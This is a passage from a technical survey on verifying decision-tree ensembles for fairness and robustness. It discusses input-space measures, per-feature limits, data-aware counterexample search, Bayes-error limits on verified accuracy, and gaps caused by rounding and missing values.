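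In another experiment, on census data, a stronger penalty on leaf values during training lowered the number of sensitive cells while accuracy barely changed. Naik and colleagues treat this as evidence that a high count can be a sign of overfitting. But the penalty also shrinks the leaf values, so fewer changes in the model's output exceed a fixed gap, even if just as many decisions change.

They suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. An estimate of 0.95% with a 10% error would not show whether a model meets that limit, since the true figure could be from 0.86% to 1.06%. More importantly, cells differ greatly in size, so 1% of the cells may cover far more or far less than 1% of the possible inputs.

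### Measuring the share of inputs

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* measures the affected share of the input space directly. Its tool, BoxQTE, uses an SMT solver to find pairs of boxes with different predictions where changing a sensitive attribute can move an input from the first box to the second. For each pair, it calculates the affected part of the first box, then adds up the sizes, counting any overlap only once. It can also allow small changes in the other attributes and ignore inputs whose predictions fall below a confidence threshold.

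BoxQTE gives lower and upper bounds on the unaffected share of the input space while it runs. If it has checked 60% of the space and found that 2% of the whole space is affected, the unaffected share must be between 58% and 98%. It checks the largest boxes first to narrow this range quickly.

The experiments used boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3. With no change allowed in the other attributes, the results were:

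| Dataset | Attribute | Share of inputs whose prediction can change |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 8.17% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | race | 2.85% |
| German credit | gender | 2.19% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | gender | 1.46% |
| Adult, census income | age | 0.36% |
| LSAC, law students | race | 0.09% |
| German credit | age | 0.04% |
| Adult | race or gender | 0% |
| LSAC | gender | 0% |

One table in the paper labels the two race results as "age", but the running times match those listed under race elsewhere. Each zero result took less than a tenth of a second to compute, probably because no tree tests the attributes involved. These zero results do not rule out indirect discrimination through related attributes.

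BoxQTE found the exact share of the input space that is affected in all 25 settings, including those that allowed small changes in other attributes, and took 131 seconds on average. Three versions of a method adapted from neural networks each finished between five and nine of the settings within ten minutes. For race on the law-student data, 0.09% of the input space is affected, but two of four testing tools found no affected input in an hour.

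A large share of affected inputs does not necessarily mean that many predictions are odd. If both features of the credit model run from 0 to 10, the strip of unexpected refusals, where x1 is between 5.4 and 5.8, covers 2.3% of the input space. But everyone with x2 above 4.3 could enter or leave that strip by changing x1, so 57% of inputs count as affected.

### Local and global evidence

Checks on test records give the most weight to the most common kinds of input, while measures of the whole input space weight every combination of values equally, including those that no real case will ever have. The Adult data have 13 attributes and 32,561 records. Even if each attribute had only ten possible values, there would be 10^13 combinations, and the records would cover about three in a billion. The 0.36% of the space where age can change the prediction could therefore contain all of the records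 or none of them.

The two approaches can give very different pictures of the same model, as the glitch searches on the robust webspam model did.

A global proof is stronger than any number of local ones. For example, a proof that the vehicle features can never change the prediction would cover every possible vehicle, not only the recorded ones in Gisolfi's test.

Local violations are usually more useful than global ones, because a counterexample very close to a real record is likely to describe a possible case, whereas a global search might return an 18-year-old with 40 years of work experience. A developer could run the global check first and, if it fails, count how many real records lie in the affected boxes.

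## Whether violating inputs could occur in real data

A counterexample close to a real record may describe a case that cannot exist. A neighbourhood contains every combination of values within the radius, including fractions of a payment and totals that do not match their parts. A proof of robustness still holds, because it covers the possible combinations too, but a violation is hard to interpret until someone has checked the counterexample.

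### One radius for a whole loan record

Suppose a lender rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values in its data, and checks an invented applicant with ε = 0.05. In the original units, this radius allows:

| Feature | Applicant | Range in the data | Values within ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $48,000 | $0 to $1,000,000 | $0 to $98,000 |
| Debt | $12,000 | $0 to $200,000 | $2,000 to $22,000 |
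| Debt divided by income | 0.25 | 0 to 2 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0 to 10 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Age | 37 | 18 to 98 | 33 to 41 |
| Employed, self-employed, unemployed (one column each) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.95 to 1, 0 to 0.05, 0 to 0.05 |

The income can double or fall to zero only because one person in the data earned a million dollars. If the highest income were $200,000, the same ε would allow a change of $10,000. The number of late payments cannot change, because 2 is the only whole number between 1.5 and 2.5, but a clerk could easily record 3 by mistake.

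Other scales have the same problem. On the logarithmic scale that Zaro uses for network traffic, ε = 0.2 lets a typical feature roughly double. But a quarter of the features the attacker controls can grow at most 1.4-fold, and another quarter can grow 2.8-fold or more.

The employment columns cannot change either. With a radius above 0.5 they could, but the neighbourhood would then include people who are employed, self-employed and unemployed at once. If the category were instead stored as a single number, with the codes 1, 2 and 3, an employed person would be closer to self-employment than to unemployment merely because of the order of the codes.

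The debt ratio should always equal debt divided by income, but a verifier varies all three features separately. The neighbourhood therefore includes an income of $98,000 with a debt of $2,000 and a ratio of 0.35, although the actual ratio would be 0.02.

Applicants cannot make themselves younger to get a loan, so a check for manipulation should keep age fixed, but a check for data-entry errors should let it vary because a clerk can mistype a date of birth.

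### Separate limits and added rules

The simplest improvement is to give each feature its own limits. As Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe, VoTE accepts a list of the features that may change, with upper and lower limits for each. If a tool takes only a single radius, the user can divide each feature, and its thresholds in the trees, by the largest change allowed for that feature, which turns a box with unequal sides into an ordinary neighbourhood of radius 1.

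To test the effect of rounding in the loan record, the lender might allow changes of $500 in income and $200 in debt and keep age, late payments and employment fixed. The debt-to-income ratio must then lie between 11,800 / 48,500 and 12,200 / 47,500, or about 0.243 and 0.257. A robustness proof for the box formed by these ranges covers every consistent record within the limits. The box also contains records whose ratio doesn't match their income and debt, so any counterexample needs to be checked for consistency.

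A MILP solver can exclude more of the impossible records, because it accepts rules that link its test variables. Two examples show how:

- **Whole numbers.** Suppose the trees test whether late payments are at most 2.3 and at most 2.7. No whole number lies between these thresholds, so both tests must have the same answer, and the user can set the two variables equal.
- **Related features.** Let pI, pD and pR be 1 if income is at most $48,000, debt is at most $12,000 and the ratio is at most 0.25. If debt passes its test and income exceeds its threshold, the ratio must be below 0.25. The rule pR ≥ pD − pI enforces this.

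An SMT solver could take the equation "ratio × income = debt" directly, but multiplying two unknowns makes the problem nonlinear and usually much slower to solve.

Zaro's exact solver kept whole-number features whole and enforced minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum. Zaro also checked the records altered by the attacks against eight identities, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered test record satisfied all eight. Averaged over the eight identities, 74% to 93% of altered records broke a given identity, and the share was already at least 74% at ε = 0.05.

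Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. At radii up to 0.2, the random forest and the boosted model each still detected at least 99.8% of the altered attacks. This is weak evidence about the effect of such rules, because the trees detected almost everything with or without the recalculation. Zaro suspects that the trees detect so many attacks because many of their tests use features outside the attacker's control, but did not check this.

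Even a record that satisfies every identity may not correspond to any real sequence of packets. A stricter test is to build the altered object itself, such as a working malware file. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) cites experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues on text, malware and botnet traffic, which suggest that changing feature values under suitable rules can replace building the object and takes a fraction of the effort.

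Limits on input changes can also reflect how much effort the changes take. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) proposes considering what each change costs an attacker and what the attacker gains from it. A verifier could do this with a weighted L1 distance, multiplying each feature's change by its cost and keeping the total within a budget. Closing an unused credit card would use little of the budget, while raising one's income by $10,000 would use a lot. Someone who wants a $500 loan would also have a smaller budget than someone who wants $50,000, because they have less to gain.

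*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) credits Simonetto and colleagues with introducing rules about relations between features, and found no other attack on tabular models that supported such rules. It also notes that a bank employee who reviews applications by hand may notice a suspicious change. Researchers had proposed several measures of how noticeable a change is, but nobody had compared them with human judgement.

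### Invalid categories in an attack

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much such rules can matter. (Their work has no connection with the verifier called Silva.) They attacked a CatBoost model that classifies network traffic from two numerical features and two categories, protocol and connection state. The table shows the share of 1,000 test records whose prediction changed:

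| Attack | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| BoundaryAttack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| A2PM | not applicable | 89.2% |

Without rules, HopSkipJumpAttack put values as high as 247,739 into category columns that should contain only 0 or 1. With rules, the program rounded whole-number features and set the largest value in each category to 1 and the others to 0.

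The program applied the rules only after the attack had finished, and this repair often restored the record's original prediction. The fall from 81.8% to 42.9% therefore does not mean that half the violations had no valid counterpart. A2PM, which takes the categories into account while it searches, changed more predictions than either unrestricted attack.

Silva and colleagues also combine such results into a robustness score, which is 100 minus the average of three measures of an attack's effect. Two measures give almost no weight to records this far from valid, while the third, the relative loss of accuracy, counts them in full. In the worst case, the model scored 73 against the unrestricted attacks and 13 against the attacks that followed the rules. Discarding impossible counterexamples after a search can therefore make a fragile model look robust. The same can happen with a verifier that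 stops at its first counterexample, so if that record is impossible, the user has to add a rule and search again.

The rules do not ensure that a change is small or that the attack still works after it. For example, a record with a different protocol may be valid but describe a different connection, in which the attack would fail.

### Searching near the training data

Writing down every rule that real records obey is impractical, so *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the training data instead. Its tool, SViM, uses two copies of the MILP encoding to search for pairs of inputs that show sensitivity to chosen features, and it steers the search in two ways.

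The first is a score for a pair of inputs. For each feature, SViM calculates the share of training records in each interval between neighbouring thresholds. The score is the product of the shares for the intervals that contain the two inputs' feature values, and SViM looks for the pair with the highest score. Because a MILP objective must be linear, the solver maximises the sum of the logarithms of the shares, which gives the same pair.

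For the three-tree credit model, suppose the training records are distributed as follows:

| Interval | Share of training records |
|---|---|
| x1 at most 5.4 | 60% |
| x1 above 5.4, up to 5.8 | 10% |
| x1 above 5.8 | 30% |
| x2 at most 4.3 | 20% |
| x2 above 4.3 | 80% |

Changing x1 alone reverses the decision only if x2 is above 4.3. Moving x1 from its lowest interval to the middle one scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0384, while moving it from the highest to the middle scores 0.0192. The solver therefore returns a pair with one point on each side of 5.4, where there are more applicants.

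SViM also uses Z3 to find boxes that contain no training records, each constraining at most three features, and excludes them from the solver's search. The experiments allowed up to 1,500 such boxes per model.

Varshney and colleagues measured the straight-line distance from the training data to the counterexample's region, leaving out the features that were allowed to vary:

| Search | Average distance |
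|---|---|
| no steering | 0.57 |
| empty boxes excluded | 0.306 |
| score maximised | 0.26 |
| both | 0.17 |

Using both methods gave a closer counterexample in about 86% of cases and a more distant one in about 12%. In an MNIST example, the solver without steering returned two shapeless blobs, one classified as a 3 and the other as an 8. With steering, it returned two images that both look like a 3 and differ in 20 pixels, and the model confidently classified one of them as an 8. A developer can recognise this misclassification as a mistake, whereas the blobs have no correct label.

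The search is also fast. Varshney and colleagues ran 1,290 checks of single features on binary models, and SViM finished each within an hour. SensPB timed out on 205 and the older MILP encoding on 153. These timings do not show how much time the steering adds. The paper gives the scale as up to 800 trees of depth 8 but lists no such ensemble. The binary models with 800 trees have an average depth of 4 or 5, and those with depth 8 have 60 trees.

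No method is likely to be fast on every model. Varshney and colleagues prove that checking sensitivity to one feature is NP-hard even if each tree has a single test, which Ahmad and colleagues had left open. Their proof again uses Subset Sum. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 8, each number gets a tree that outputs either 0 or that number. Another tree tests the sensitive feature and outputs −8.5 or −7.5. Changing that feature reverses the sign of the total only if the other trees' outputs add up to exactly 8.

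### What closeness does not guarantee

A counterexample can be very close to the training data and still be impossible. On census data, the unsteered search for sensitivity to age returned a record of someone who had never worked but worked 92 hours a week. Steering the search reduced the distance to the training data from 0.657 to 0.019. The resulting record describes a self-employed person with a doctorate who works 40 hours a week, but it lists this person as both female and a husband.

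This contradiction may be harmless, because the nearest training record describes a man and is so close that the counterexample's region probably includes men too. In the search for sensitivity to sex, the contradiction arises because the definition of sensitivity required SViM to change the person's sex from male to female while keeping "husband" fixed.

In a diabetes example, the prediction changed when blood pressure rose from 70 to 79, at a distance of 0.03 from the data. The record has 0.000002 pregnancies, which a rule requiring whole numbers would have excluded. Its skin thickness and insulin are both 0, as in the nearest training record. Nobody has a skin thickness of zero, so these zeros probably stand for missing measurements, and a search that stays close to the data can reproduce such errors.

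Another weakness of the score is that it treats the features as independent. Suppose half the applicants are students with low incomes and the other half are surgeons with high incomes. A student with a high income gets a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as every real applicant. Excluding boxes that contain no training records can remove this combination, but a future applicant may fall into one of those boxes. Finding no pair outside the excluded boxes therefore does not prove that the model is insensitive everywhere.

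### When similar cases have different outcomes

Some violations would remain even if every record in the neighbourhood were realistic, because similar applicants can have different outcomes, for example if one later loses their job. If two applicants have identical records but different outcomes, any model will misclassify one of them. Such exact conflicts can be rare. Zaro found only 28 conflicting records among about 2.1 million and removed them before training.

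The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given population. If p(k | x) is the probability that a case with features x has label k, then

Bayes error = average over all x of ( 1 − max over k of p(k | x) )

A model's verified accuracy cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy, which cannot exceed 1 minus the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness lowers the limit further. Their experiments use neural networks, but the Bayes error is defined over all possible classifiers, so the basic limit also applies to tree ensembles.

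Suppose loan applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on a single feature x. Everyone below 4 defaults, everyone above 6 repays, and half of those in between repay. The middle group makes up 20% of applicants, and even the best possible model is wrong about half of them. The Bayes error is therefore 10%, so no model can be more than 90% accurate.

Now let ε = 0.5. A one-test tree that approves applicants above 5 is not locally robust for those between 4.5 and 5.5. They are 10% of all applicants, and the tree classifies half of them correctly, so its verified accuracy is 5 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy of 90%, or 85%. No other model can do better. If a model predicts both classes, a strip at least 1 wide must separate the applicants it robustly refuses from those it robustly approves, and this strip lowers verified accuracy least where the classes overlap. A model that predicts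 only one class is 50% accurate.

Zhang and Sun derive their main limit from a stricter requirement, under which the model must match every label that could occur in the neighbourhood. In the example, this requirement rules out everyone between 3.5 and 6.5 and leaves 70%. The one-test tree's verified accuracy is higher than 70%, so the limit does not apply to verified accuracy in its usual sense.

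They also give a formula for the usual sense. It produces the correct 85% here, but it isn't always an upper limit. Suppose only applicants between 4.4 and 5.6 default and everyone else repays. With ε = 0.5, the formula gives a limit of about 80%, because it excludes everyone within 0.5 of 4.4 or 5.6, as if every model had to place boundaries there. But a model that approves everybody is locally robust everywhere and correct for 88%.

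Their numerical results are therefore better treated as estimates. For Moons, a synthetic dataset with two crescent-shaped classes, the formula gives 85.72% at ε = 0.15, and a network trained for robustness reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 it gives 67.49%, while the best published method had reached 62.84%.

The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on an estimate of how images are distributed between the known examples. Yang and colleagues found that training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, far more than twice the radius of 2/255 used here. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information and that people disagree about the labels of many CIFAR-10 images. For tabular data, the matching limit of Vos and Verwer is safer because it uses only recorded cases, but it doesn't cover unrecorded ones.

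### The formula and the program in use

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical formula, but a lender runs a program, and the two can treat the same record differently.

Rounding is one way violating inputs could occur in real data. Many tree libraries store thresholds as 32-bit numbers. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani note that there are 1,065,353,217 such numbers from 0 to 1, but the format still can't represent every decimal exactly. The nearest 32-bit number to 5.4, for example, is about 5.4000000954. If a tree tests whether x1 is below this threshold, a program that keeps the input 5.4 in 64-bit form sends it left, while one that first converts it to 32 bits sends it right, because the input then equals the threshold. Such cases are more common than the tiny gap suggests, because tables contain many round numbers. The gaps between 32-bit numbers also widen for large values. Just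 above 16,777,216, the format can represent only even whole numbers, so a balance of $20,000,001 becomes $20,000,000.

Some library flaws do not create such a mismatch. In *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost*, Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda (2026) found a hidden tolerance that can stop XGBoost from learning very small target values. This affects only training, so a verifier that reads the finished trees still checks the right model.

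Missing values are a larger gap, because no neighbourhood of numbers includes a blank field. At each test, XGBoost sends a missing value down a default branch set during training. In the credit model, suppose a missing x1 goes to the "yes" leaf of tree A and the "no" leaf of tree C, each worth +2. No numerical value of x1 reaches both leaves. The applicant at (5.6, 3.5) has a sum of −4, and the refusal is locally robust up to a radius of 0.8. If the same applicant leaves x1 blank, the sum is 2 − 2 + 2 = +2 and the model approves.

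To cover inputs with missing values, a verifier has to check each combination of missing fields separately or add a variable that switches a feature to its default branches. Varshney and colleagues removed all rows with missing values before training, so their results do not address such inputs.

Preprocessing can also enlarge a change before it reaches the trees. If a lender rounds incomes to the nearest thousand, $48,499 becomes 48 and $48,501 becomes 49. A $2 difference in the application becomes a $1,000 difference in the model's input, which a proof for changes of up to $500 in that input does not cover. The lender should work out the range of model inputs that possible changes to the application form can produce, and verify that range. A counterexample should also be tested through the whole process, starting from a form that someone could submit.
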